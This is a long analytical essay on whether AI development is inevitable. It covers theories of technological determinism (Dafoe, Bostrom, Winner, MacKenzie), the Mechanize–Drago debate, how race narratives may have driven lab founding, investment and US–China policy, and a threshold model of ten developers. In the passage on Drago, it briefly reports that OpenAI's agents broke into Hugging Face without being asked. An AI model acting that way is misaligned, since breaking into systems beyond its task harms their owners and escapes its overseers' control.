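In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a reason why societies might end up with the same technologies, which he called military–economic adaptationism. States and companies compete, and some of them adopt a technology that makes them stronger or richer. Others are free to refuse it, but those that do tend to lose wars or markets, or else give in and copy the winners. Eventually the technology spreads everywhere without anyone having to plan it, even if most people would have preferred to live without it.

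Dafoe argued that determinists and their opponents could both be right, depending on the scale. Someone who studies one company over five years sees people making decisions, while someone who studies many states over several centuries may see a pattern that none of those states chose.

The AI race of 2026 involves few companies and a short time. Borretti counts only two companies at the frontier, both in one city and spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and only two countries in the race. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. His count of companies is too low, because Google DeepMind also trains frontier models, but one or two more make little difference to his argument. A determinist could say that the small number is temporary, since any given level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. If so, AI would be harder to hold back later, which would make now a better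 time to try.

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested a similar mechanism on two centuries of data. They found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states, and argue that leaders facing more competition push adoption harder because they fear attack or coercion. Most of the technologies came from abroad, so the study is weaker evidence about invention than about adoption. It supports Dafoe's view that competition drives technology. But it also means that the pressure varies with relations between states, and a treaty or a change in the balance of power could weaken it.

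Barnett and colleagues use competition to explain the obvious counterexamples. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, and human cloning because it would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage. Nuclear weapons, they say, have no substitute and spread despite efforts to stop them. Drago objects that they have narrowed their claim from technologies in general to those that offer a decisive advantage. He also thinks the narrower claim can't be disproved, because they can always decide afterwards that a technology nobody built wouldn't have been decisive.

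Barnett and colleagues could meet this objection by naming the decisive technologies in advance. AI would be on the list, since the companies and governments racing to build it already treat it as decisive. The narrower claim could then be tested, because it predicts that those companies and governments won't give AI up.

Drago's main example is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for solar power while it was still too expensive to compete, and panels became cheap as manufacturers made more of them. Solar power then succeeded through competition, but people had changed the relative prices. Barnett and colleagues could accept all of this, because solar panels are a substitute for coal. To apply the example to AI, Drago needs a substitute for worker-replacing AI.

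### What people can do in the end

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more cautious claim about the very long run in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

Bostrom names two ways this could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of work would ever achieve it. Or people might never develop some technology they could have developed, even though research in general continues. A permanent, successful ban on superintelligence could be an example of the second.

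He doubts such exceptions because progress elsewhere makes a neglected technology easier to develop, and may eventually make it so easy that a tiny effort is enough. This is a serious problem for a ban on AI. If governments banned the training of more capable models but chips and other software went on improving, the cost of breaking the ban would fall every year, and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller projects. The condition about development ceasing wouldn't help, because it concerns research as a whole, most of which would continue under a ban on AI.

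However, the conjecture includes no dates, and Bostrom leaves room for a great deal of choice. Funding can speed up one capability and delay another. He accepts that if history ran again, there might be no industrial revolution, and inventions might arrive only slowly. He adds that people who obtain a capability may never use it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and the laws in force at the time. A government could fully accept the conjecture and still spend fifty years making sure that superintelligence came after the means to control it.

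### From "inevitable" to "hasten it"

Barnett and colleagues illustrate the last step of their argument with cleaning a room. A company can give a cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm, but a person still has to be there. If the company builds a robot that needs no help, it can make a thousand of them and clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the same is true of virtually every job, so AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that assists them.

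Drago hopes that AI that assists people can keep up with AI that replaces them. He proposes models that learn from one person's knowledge and work only for that person, and very powerful systems for narrow tasks such as predicting the shapes of proteins. He argues that assistants might also improve faster, because they would have far more customers than systems that companies buy to replace their staff. He wrote this when autonomous agents were still unreliable, and he argued partly that assistants were more useful. That argument is weaker now, since by the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face without being asked to. He admits that he can't guarantee his approach will work.

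Barnett and colleagues say that full automation will win and that the "only real choice" is whether to hasten it or wait for others to. But they also say that bans and regulation can delay a technology, so even if they are right about the outcome, slowing it down is a third choice. Borretti compares their kind of reasoning to saying "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?" He suggests that anyone who calls a technology inevitable should also say how many years it will take.

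In September 2026, Amodei proposed gaining a year or two. In the stream analogy, such a delay is a barrier, and Barnett and colleagues give no reason to think a barrier couldn't hold that long. Even determinism as strong as theirs is therefore compatible with the slowdown that developers now say they would join.

They oppose delay because they think full automation would be good. They expect great wealth, cures that could extend billions of lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain. If they are right, delay would deprive people of these benefits whether or not automation was inevitable. But inevitability would be a reason to put automation off for as long as possible if they are wrong. The case for hurrying therefore depends on the benefits, which they defend in a few paragraphs.

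Barnett was less cheerful in an article from earlier in 2025, which Drago quotes. There, Barnett put the chance of human wages falling below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years, and two in three within 100. Mechanize has since argued that redistribution would let most people live better than they do now. Drago doubts that people with no economic value could make anyone share with them.

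Some determinists have the same worry. *Water Above the Ocean* is a reply by a self-described technodeterminist who thinks that a society's form of production largely shapes its politics, and who therefore fears that governments may treat people worse once AI means they no longer need people's work. The selection Dafoe described does not remove this worry, because it favours whatever makes states and companies strong, which need not make people's lives better.

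The same reply compares AI to the end of the British Empire. Britain was too small to rule so much of the world forever, so India, Canada and Australia were always going to become independent. But Canada and Australia left gradually, while in India millions lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. Even if independence was certain, the way each country reached it mattered very much.

### Who gains from the claim

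Barnett and colleagues end with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." Drago thinks recruitment explains the whole argument, because few people can do this work and they are easier to hire if they believe it will happen without them. He adds that anyone who truly thought an outcome was inevitable wouldn't need to work for it.

He is wrong about that, because someone who is sure automation is coming can still want it to come sooner. But then Mechanize must think the date can change. If engineers can speed up automation by joining the company, enough of them could presumably delay it by not joining.

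Investors have an obvious interest too. In 2023 Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, wrote essays urging the United States to develop AI as fast as possible. He argued that the greatest risk was that China would achieve global dominance in AI, and that slowing AI down would cause deaths. He was mainly making the ceding-ground claim and a claim about benefits. Arguing against people who wanted to restrict AI would have had little point if he had thought they were bound to fail.

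In a more recent essay in *Palladium*, Zimmerman (2026) rejected determinism. He wrote that technology has an internal logic and that people rarely leave a technology unused. But he argued that technology's development also depends on chance, as biological evolution does, and that people decide which technologies to develop and how far to take them. Zimmerman founded a venture capital firm and co-founded a start-up that uses AI for intellectual property work, so he also has something to gain, since a public that feels in control of AI is probably less afraid of buying it. So does Drago, who co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds the kind of personal AI he recommends.

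None of these interests makes anyone's argument false. Hall and Héroult still discovered the same process, even if Mechanize has an interest in hiring. But an interest is a good reason to check what a writer has left out. Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs had in common with the Spanish but don't mention that the Aztecs had no carts. Drago's main examples of steering technology are solar power, the Moon landing and the AI industry itself, and in all three people made a technology arrive sooner. He doesn't give a comparable example of rivals who all gave up something they expected to be decisive.

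## The case that the claim creates the race it describes

Some critics of the inevitability claim think that years of hearing it have helped to start the AI race and keep it going. Determinists explain the race by competition, but competitors act on what they believe about one another. Langdon Winner made the general point in *Prophets of Inevitability* (MIT Technology Review, 1998), writing that if everyone thinks technological trends are inescapable, "they probably will become so". He worried that people who ought to be deciding how to use technology in schools, clinics and workplaces might see no point in fighting the inevitable. Many of the people who build and pay for AI also believe the claim, which gives it more ways of coming true.

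### Forecasts that engineers aim for

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), disputed the idea that technologies follow a "natural trajectory". He argued that steady patterns of technical progress last partly because engineers expect them to last and plan accordingly.

His best example is the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, designers broadly agreed that supercomputers would become about ten times as fast every five years, and they used that estimate to judge how fast their next machine had to be. The designer of the ETA 10 told MacKenzie he had decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told him that new components would probably make it four times as fast, so he used enough processors in parallel to supply the remaining factor of 2.5.

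The forecast also limited what designers attempted. A faster machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail, and few supercomputers sold for more than $20 million, so a tenfold improvement seemed realistic. Everyone involved wanted faster computers and would have built them without the forecast, which mainly affected how much faster each new machine was.

Missile accuracy is more like AI, because some of the people involved didn't want it. They feared that very accurate missiles would tempt a government to strike first at its enemy's nuclear weapons. But they often assumed that accuracy was bound to improve and that no arms control agreement could stop it. They therefore felt unable to oppose the improvement, and MacKenzie counts their lack of opposition as one of the factors that made it possible. He describes the mechanisation of manual work similarly. Workers feared for their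 jobs and some managers disliked the expense, but a powerful argument for buying the machines was that rival firms would buy them and drive firms without them out of business.

MacKenzie didn't think every prophecy fulfils itself. Many confident predictions about technology turn out to be false, and he accepted that the physical world limits what people can build. He also didn't try to measure how much the belief contributed to missile accuracy, and the effect of such beliefs on AI is also hard to measure.

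### Laboratories founded against other laboratories

Several leading AI companies exist partly because their founders distrusted the companies already in the field. OpenAI began in 2015 as Altman's plan to build AI before Google did, and Musk distrusted Google for his own reasons. *Making Sense of the Death Race* (If Anyone Builds It), an online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that Musk fell out with Google's co-founder Larry Page over whether human extinction was acceptable for the sake of progress in AI. Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

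Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that after OpenAI released GPT-3, an early language model, in 2020, researchers alarmed by the company's pace left to found Anthropic. Musk launched xAI in 2023, after quarrelling with OpenAI's other founders. Sutskever has since left OpenAI as well and founded Safe Superintelligence. The fear of one laboratory had led, directly or indirectly, to at least three more, and each gave the next founder another competitor to worry about.

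Musk said in June 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make *Terminator* real, but had then realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Given a choice between watching and taking part, he said, "I'd rather be a participant." He was using the claim that AI will be built with or without him as a reason to build it. His account is odd, since he had co-founded OpenAI ten years earlier. He also said that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it, which suggests that he was curious as well as resigned.

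The founders' statements are good evidence that people started laboratories because of what they believed about other laboratories, but they don't show that those beliefs were false. The Last National Bank was sound until the rumour spread, whereas Google really was working on AI in 2015. The claim is self-fulfilling only if Google would have moved more slowly, or stopped short, had nobody set out to beat it. That is plausible, because Google published the design behind modern language models but OpenAI turned such models into ChatGPT. Transformer reports that senior officials in the Biden administration became much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release. If so, OpenAI, which was founded on the belief that AI would be built anyway, convinced other people of it by releasing ChatGPT.

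### Recruits who think the work will happen without them

The companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes a hypothetical OpenAI researcher who thinks the company may destroy the world. If the researcher left, OpenAI would carry on, and if OpenAI closed, Google would. Staying brings a salary of six or seven figures and perhaps some fame. People who reason this way take the job, and together they do the work that each of them thought would happen anyway. The companion adds that some employees of AI companies openly say that a race to the bottom is inevitable and that they might as well join in. Mechanize appealed to the same belief when it advertised for engineers to "accelerate the inevitable".

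A recruit is right to feel replaceable if many other people can do the job. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) described research groups competing for "a limited pool of talented researchers", and Altman's 2015 plan depended on recruiting many of the best 50 or so. A refusal from one of them would have set the project back somewhat. One person probably matters less now that the companies are much larger, but employees can also act together, as the more than 1,200 signers of the slowdown statement did.

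The evidence about recruits is weaker than the evidence about founders because it comes mostly from critics rather than the recruits themselves. Even the companion expresses doubt that this reasoning is the main explanation. It gives more weight to optimism, to a culture that has got used to extreme risks, and to people who say that AI could kill everyone without quite believing it. It also notes that AI researchers now say China will build AI if they don't, a reason they didn't give when OpenAI began. Because that reason is new, it probably isn't what made them start working on AI.

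### Money raised on the forecast

In the essay *The inevitability fetish*, jodi7768 argues that AI companies raise the money they need for data, computing power and energy by telling investors that AI is inevitable. If they stopped saying so, they would raise less, and AI would become less inevitable.

Nieborg, Karppi and boyd (2025), in *The Power of Inevitability*, studied 44 texts by and about OpenAI, including blog posts, podcasts, leaked emails and testimony to Congress. They quote OpenAI's January 2025 claim that about $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects, and that if the United States didn't attract the money, it would go to projects backed by China. OpenAI assumed that investors would spend the money on AI and left open only which country would get it.

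Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar forecast in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, in which he called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing infrastructure and energy to beat China to AGI. Shortly afterwards, Transformer reports, he launched a hedge fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. If enough investors act on a forecast like his, they pay for the predicted computing power, and its owners then need someone to use it.

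A company that has committed to spending on this scale needs revenue and political support to match. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal, according to Transformer. The company cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and relax copyright rules on training data.

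But the inevitability claim is not enough to sell shares in any particular company. If ten equally able companies are certain to build the same thing, competition between them may leave little profit for any of them. An investor in OpenAI also has to believe OpenAI will win, or at least that its products will sell. The claim gives people a better reason to invest in chips and electricity, which every developer has to buy. Nieborg and colleagues conclude that AI's inevitability is more "an object of desire" than a fact, but the texts they studied mostly show what OpenAI said, not what persuaded its investors.

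### Governments that hear the claim

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could compete with it. One official later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition in America would let Chinese companies get ahead.

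Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were already warning that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, even without an actual race. They also wrote that this talk reflected real changes in strategy, including China's announcement. So talk and competition grew together, and we can't tell from the early history which was driving the other.

American policy moved in the same direction as the talk of a race. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, officials in 2021 and 2022 first tried to prevent the misuse of advanced AI in general but ended up focusing on China in particular. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. Two years later a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and the Trump administration opened its 2025 plan by announcing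 a race for "global dominance".

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh objected in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China to justify it.

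*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) puts more of the responsibility on governments, attributing the idea of an AI cold war largely to state actors and policy pundits who see AI as a matter of national security. If officials would have reached that view without help from Silicon Valley, little would have changed if the companies had stayed silent.

Grace Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes how the story of an AI race could make itself true. The more Western countries treat AI as a contest that only one side can win, the more China feels it has to catch up, and its efforts then seem to prove the West right. She notes that after the American chip controls, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the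 controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

This is evidence that China responded to the controls. A government that can't buy chips has good reason to make them, whether or not anyone has told it that AI is inevitable. The fund was also China's third in a decade, so its policy of building a chip industry is older than the controls of 2022. Ó hÉigeartaigh's two main points are in some tension, because if China still isn't racing to superintelligence after years of American talk, the talk has not yet made it race. Rendall and colleagues argue that China may feel compelled to race in the future, which is a reasonable warning but doesn't show that it has already done so.

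The inevitability claim could still come true if only one side races. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that physicists might soon make an extremely powerful new kind of bomb, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The letter helped start the Manhattan Project. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) notes that Germany never mounted a sustained effort, and that Einstein came to regret signing. The fear of a German bomb was mistaken, but it led the Americans to build one. Another country might have done so later, since the physics was known in several.

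Talk of a race can also speed up American companies by removing rules at home, whatever the Chinese government does. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and cites Senator Ted Cruz, who argued that America would beat China by innovating faster, not by regulating AI as Europe does. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's firm warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Lawfare, lobbyists used the same argument to support a moratorium on state AI laws. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* records that one executive told senators not to copy "regulations that China has put in place". But if China regulates its own companies, competition with it is presumably a weaker reason for America to avoid regulation.

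These examples show that companies and politicians use the argument, but not that legislators would have passed strict laws without it. There is some evidence that the argument also weakens supporters of regulation in China. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the first line of the American plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

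### Ten developers

A simple model shows when such beliefs decide the outcome. Suppose ten developers could build very capable AI. Each is willing to fall behind one or two rivals but not three, so each will build it only if it expects at least three of the others to do so.

If all ten developers expect the others to build, they all build, and if they all expect the others to hold back, nobody builds. Their expectations prove correct either way. No outcome in between lasts. When one to three developers are building, each of them sees at most two others building and wants to stop. When three to nine are building, every developer holding back sees at least three building and wants to start.

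The developers have the same abilities and wishes in both outcomes, and only their expectations differ. If nobody is building and all ten hear a false rumour that at least three of the others have started, they all start and make the rumour true, as the depositors do in Merton's bank run.

Getting back is harder because once all ten are building, one developer stopping doesn't change what the other nine do, since each still sees eight rivals. Even if seven stop together, each of them sees three developers still building and has a reason to start again. If eight stop, the last two see only one rival each and stop too. A developer in this position can truthfully say that stopping alone would be useless and that it would stop if enough others did.

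Now suppose that three of the ten will build regardless of what the others do. The other seven see three rivals building and follow, so the claim that AI will be built anyway is true even if no one believed it in advance. But if only two will build regardless, the other eight hold back unless they expect a third to build, and talk can again determine whether they go ahead.

Real developers have different thresholds. Suppose the first builds regardless, the second if one other is building, the third if two are, and so on up to the tenth, which needs all nine others. Then all ten enter, one after another. If the second developer needs two others instead of one, only the first builds, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. The chain from Google to OpenAI to Anthropic and xAI looks something like this, which suggests that the founding of one company could have mattered a great deal.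 But somebody else might have founded a similar company a year or two later.

Which case AI resembles depends on how many developers would have built it regardless. Google seems to have been one, since it was already working on AI in 2015 and Page wanted digital minds for their own sake. OpenAI's founders later gave AI's benefits as their first reason, but Altman's original email was about getting ahead of Google. Anthropic's justification begins with the condition that powerful AI is coming regardless, and Musk says he joined in because it was happening anyway. If we take these statements at face value, there may have been only one or two determined developers in 2015, few enough for beliefs to have made a difference.

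More companies would probably build AI regardless of their rivals now than in 2015. Those that entered because of their rivals have since acquired customers, investors and data centres, which would give them reasons to continue even if they learned that some rivals were stopping. The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba also say they want to build AGI, though their companies spend far less. The claim that AI will be built anyway was partly self-fulfilling in 2015, but by 2026 it may therefore have become true whether or not developers believe it.

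The model treats building AI as a yes-or-no decision, but the 2026 debate is mostly about speed. Amodei and Altman have talked about slowing down, not about giving up AI. A company that would build AI regardless might build it more slowly if it expected its rivals to slow down, so beliefs about rivals could affect the pace even if they no longer affect whether anyone builds AI.

### Profit, curiosity and rivalry without the talk

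Someone who doubts that talk matters can accept all the quotations and still say the race had other causes. A machine that can do most jobs would be worth an enormous amount. Scientists have wanted to build one for its own sake, as Page and to some extent Musk did. Governments want any technology that strengthens their armies and economies. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, restrained only by money and physics. People with these motives don't need to hear that AI is inevitable before they try to build it.

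They don't need to believe in superintelligence either. *China won't win the AI race*, a forum post whose writer regrets the race, points out that a gradual economic, military and industrial advantage looks like reason enough to compete. The Trump administration's AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, for example, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", yet the administration wants global dominance in AI and faster construction of data centres. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh concedes that people who regard superintelligence as a fantasy will still support some of the same actions, because they want their country to stay ahead in an important but ordinary technology (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

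The timing also partly supports the sceptics. At least one official thought Altman's warnings in 2017 were a sales pitch, while officials took AGI much more seriously after they saw ChatGPT. A working product seems to have persuaded them better than years of prediction, although somebody had to fund the years of work behind it.

Still, the two most recent American administrations faced the same rival and chose different policies. Biden's officials increasingly believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance, so they tried to keep advanced chips from China. Several of Trump's officials reject that belief and think America wins if the world runs on American technology. His administration has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States isn't consistently racing either.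 Both administrations wanted to beat China, so rivalry alone doesn't explain why one restricted sales that the other allowed. Beliefs about AGI are part of the explanation, and Nvidia's interest in selling chips probably is too.

The belief that the race has a finish line may matter most. If the first country to reach it wins permanently, a six-month delay could decide the outcome, but if AI gives its users a gradual advantage, as electricity did, a country can fall six months behind and catch up. Lawfare argues that competition in AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks quickly between developers. If that is right, governments have much less reason to hurry, even if they keep competing.

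### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

We would learn most from a case in which people changed their minds about their rivals while the profits at stake stayed the same. Suppose American officials became convinced that China was not trying to reach superintelligence. If they then accepted stricter rules for American companies, fear of China had been the obstacle. If they still opposed the rules for the sake of growth or exports, that fear had mostly been an excuse.

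Private records would also help, since people have less reason to invent justifications when they aren't addressing regulators. Altman's 2015 email is useful in this way, though he was also pitching his project to a potential funder. Better evidence would be minutes from a board that brought a training run forward after hearing about a competitor, or an investor's reasons for pulling out once a slowdown seemed likely.

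Researchers could test the claim's effect directly with a survey experiment. They would randomly assign engineers, investors or legislators to read either that rivals will build AI whatever happens or that rivals would hold back if others did. They would then ask the engineers whether they would take a job at an AI company, the investors whether they would fund one, and the legislators whether they would vote to regulate it. A clear difference between the groups would mean that the claim can change people's minds. The experiment wouldn't show whether the claim changed the minds of the few people who founded and financed the laboratories, and some engineers who turn down a job on a questionnaire might accept a real offer.

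MacKenzie asked a designer where his target came from. Researchers could ask AI companies how they chose the size and date of their next training run. If the companies choose a target to match what they expect a rival to release, their beliefs about rivals help to set the pace, as the forecast did for supercomputers. If each company trains the largest model it can afford as soon as the chips arrive, those beliefs matter mainly by affecting how much money investors will give it.

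## Langdon Winner's account of what technology demands

An AI company's own earlier decisions can also put it under pressure. Once it has signed contracts for chips and electricity, it has to find the money for them, even if every rival slows down. The political theorist Langdon Winner studied this kind of pressure in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He wrote about cars, power stations and weapons, and wanted to explain why so many intelligent people felt that technology had escaped human control even though humans had made it.

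### What a choice commits people to

Winner's technological imperative is conditional. If people choose a technology as their means of getting something they want, they must also provide "the entire set of means to the means", which is everything the technology needs in order to work. He saw nothing mysterious in this, since an engineer could list these requirements for any machine.

In Winner's account, a technology requires resources as well as other machines, skills and organisations. A car is little use without mechanics, fuel and roads. A new technology can also make something scarce that nobody had thought of as a resource. Hearts, for example, became scarce only once surgeons could transplant them.

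The things a technology requires have requirements of their own. Winner quotes the historian David Landes on the industrial revolution, when textile machines needed steam engines and coal. The machines and engines needed iron, which took more coal to make. Factories needed distant raw materials and customers, so people built railways and steamships, which needed still more iron and coal. A mill owner who bought a steam engine wasn't deciding to build a railway network. Winner concludes that even a clear-sighted choice may be partly blind, because people rarely know in advance everything a technology will require.

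He admitted that this logic isn't special to machines. "Having a technology is very much like having a child," he wrote, because one decision commits people to a long series of others. Parents have to feed their child, but that doesn't show that they had to have one. Similarly, Winner's imperative applies only after people have chosen a goal and a technology for reaching it. If they then refuse to supply what the technology needs, it doesn't work, and they have to do without it or find another way.

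People tend to lose sight of that option once they depend on the technology for comfort or survival. Winner therefore thought that the imperative becomes a moral standard by which people judge whether proposals are sane. By that standard, a country that runs on electricity must build as many power stations as it needs, and anyone who objects seems guilty of "malice, stupidity, or madness", a judgment Winner described without endorsing. But an objector may be asking whether the country needs so much electricity or could generate it differently, and insisting that the country must have power doesn't answer either question.

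Balabanian (1979) draws on Winner in *Technology, Freedom and Individual Autonomy* and gives an example from the fuel shortages of the 1970s. Americans had arranged their homes, shops and workplaces around the car, yet their leaders urged them to drive less, as if driving were a free choice. Buyers could choose a car's model, colour and upholstery, but most people couldn't choose to go without a car.

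### Drifting by choice

In the 1960s a schoolteacher in northern Finland started taking a snowmobile on fishing trips. The Skolt Sami, who herded reindeer there with skis and dog sleds, saw how useful it was and bought their own. Winner retells the story from a study by the anthropologist Pertti Pelto.

With snowmobiles, the herders could do the yearly roundup in one operation, so they stopped spending the winter close to their animals. The reindeer went wild, and after that only an organised group of herders on snowmobiles could round them up. The herds shrank, possibly because the stampedes put too much strain on pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost money to buy and run, and many families had to sell their animals and give up herding. A society that had been highly equal soon had clear winners and losers.

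The Skolts freely chose the snowmobile as a faster way to herd reindeer, but it also led to inequality and a herd they could no longer manage on skis, neither of which they had chosen. They couldn't easily go back, because the snowmobile had changed the reindeer.

Winner uses the term drift for what happens when people adopt many technologies, each for narrow reasons, and the combined effects change a society in ways nobody chose. Democratic politics deals with drift badly, because people organise to defend an interest only when they know it is under threat. By the time they find out, the change has often happened, and all they can ask for is compensation.

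Some of these effects are impossible to foresee, but Winner thought people could have predicted and prevented many others, such as the rising noise in cities. He described unintended consequences as "not not intended", meaning that nobody planned them but nobody planned to prevent them either. People expect a new technology to do more than its inventors had in mind, and they accept the bad surprises for the sake of the good ones. Children had been watching television for almost thirty years before researchers seriously asked how it affected them. Winner used the term "voluntary determinism" for this willingness to drift, which suits people as long as nobody insists on knowing too early where they are going.

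Winner attributes runaway change to a real process, such as the chain from textile machines to railways, and to people's disposition to let it continue. He found that disposition in the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Wiener feared in 1947 that his field would help to concentrate power in the hands of the unscrupulous, but he thought that scientists who suppressed it would only leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". Altman made the same ceding-ground claim almost seventy years later, when he proposed to build AI before Google did.

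### Changing the goal to suit the tool

Winner noticed that people often adjust what they want to suit the tools they have. He called this reverse adaptation. It is the opposite of how people usually think they use technology, which is to decide what they want, choose a tool for it and judge the result against what they wanted.

One of Winner's examples is the College Board examination, which American students take before applying to university. A computer marked it, so it could test only what students could show by filling in squares. Students and teachers learned what counted, many students spent much of their last school year practising for the examination, and people began to worry that basic writing skills were getting worse. Schools began to fit education to an examination that was meant to measure it. In a note on Winner's book, Mars Hill Audio points out that Merton had earlier described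 how technique turns means into ends, so that people come to value know-how for its own sake.

Winner thought reverse adaptation mattered most in very large systems such as electricity networks, railways and weapons programmes. He used "system" to mean the whole combination of machines and people, with the people "fully present, acting, and thinking". In a large system, each part depends on many others, and a failure in one can stop the rest, so the managers plan years ahead and try to control whatever they depend on. Customers and voters are supposed to decide what the system is for, but they can change their minds. That makes them as risky as an unreliable supplier and gives the managers a reason to control them too.

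Winner described five patterns this can take. The most familiar is controlling the market. Following the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, he listed three ways to do it. A company can buy its suppliers, use its size to dictate prices, or fix prices and quantities in advance through long contracts, which are safest when signed with governments.

Managers can also gain influence over the politicians and regulators who are meant to supervise them. Winner cited American railways, oil companies, food and drug producers and public utilities. He wrote that political scientists had documented many times how such industries came to dominate their regulators, yet people still seemed shocked to discover it. He thought the best examples, though, were public bodies like the Army Corps of Engineers, which could more or less write its own instructions.

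A third pattern appears when a system has achieved its purpose. After NASA put men on the Moon, its officials proposed a space shuttle, journeys to Mars and colonies on asteroids. Winner thought all these proposals rested on the same argument, that the country shouldn't break up such a capable team. He summed it up as "Give the system something to do. Anything." Similarly, the United States might not need a particular bomber, but the manufacturers needed the contract and their home cities needed the jobs.

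Managers may also create the demand they then meet. Winner refused to call the resulting needs false, because someone who badly wants an automatic garage door opener really does want it. But the want isn't independent of the company that makes the openers, so it can't serve as an outside check on what the company produces.

In the remaining pattern, the people who run a system find a crisis that only its expansion can solve.

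### Threats and shortages

A system can succeed so well that people have as much of its product as they want. It then stops growing, and its managers have to find another reason for it to grow. Because they know far more about its condition than outsiders do, they can publish the facts that suggest an urgent need and leave out the rest.

Winner says that this need not involve lying. Every figure may be accurate, and the managers may believe their own warnings, but they are the people most likely to notice evidence that the country needs more of what they do.

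Some of these crises are threats, in which officials say that a well-armed enemy is busy while their own country is asleep. According to Winner, the US Department of Defense always had several such stories in preparation. If Congress lost interest in a new weapon, the latest intelligence would reveal a "gap" in that area. The most famous was the missile gap that Americans feared in the late 1950s.

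Winner thought this worked best when defence organisations on two continents could each point to the other, an arrangement he called "the perfect circle". Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each. Each country's generals predict that the other side will soon have 150, and ask for 50 more to match it. Both governments pay, so both predictions come true, and the next year each side's generals can ask for a total of 200.

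The circle resembles Merton's story of two nations that arm because they think war is inevitable, but here nobody has to start with a false belief. Each side correctly predicts that the other will build more missiles but overlooks its own contribution to that decision.

Other crises are shortages, as when an electricity company announces that it is running short of power and must build more stations. Winner accepted that the shortage might be real. But the company may be almost the only source of information about it, so outsiders can see the shortage but can't ask what caused it or how else they might deal with it. He was especially struck by power companies that spent millions advertising luxury appliances while warning of an energy crisis. They were encouraging the demand that they then cited as a reason to expand.

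Winner offered the five patterns as a hypothesis, and claimed only that more large systems would follow them as such systems came to dominate modern life. He suggested that researchers could check how much of the American federal budget, or of consumer spending, followed these patterns and how much followed the usual order of goals first and tools second. He didn't check this himself, so his examples show that reverse adaptation happens but not how often. Managers also don't always get what they ask for. Congress stopped funding one of his examples, the American supersonic airliner, in 1971.

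### Whether he blames the wrong thing

Winner often writes as if systems had wishes and made decisions, and some critics think such language hides the people responsible. The industrial engineer Seymour Melman, who studied the American military economy, objected to this way of thinking before Winner's book appeared. "Men may be captives, but only of other men," Melman wrote. He argued that people who believe a weapons system has trapped them will stop looking for the officials who run it and feel powerless.

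Winner quoted this objection and agreed that his approach was one-sided and that the idea of autonomous technology could be dangerous. He defended the approach because the usual ways of talking about politics left out questions he thought important. In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, he also accepted that studying the society around a technology was a "needed corrective" to simple determinism. He meant his own theory to add to such studies rather than replace them.

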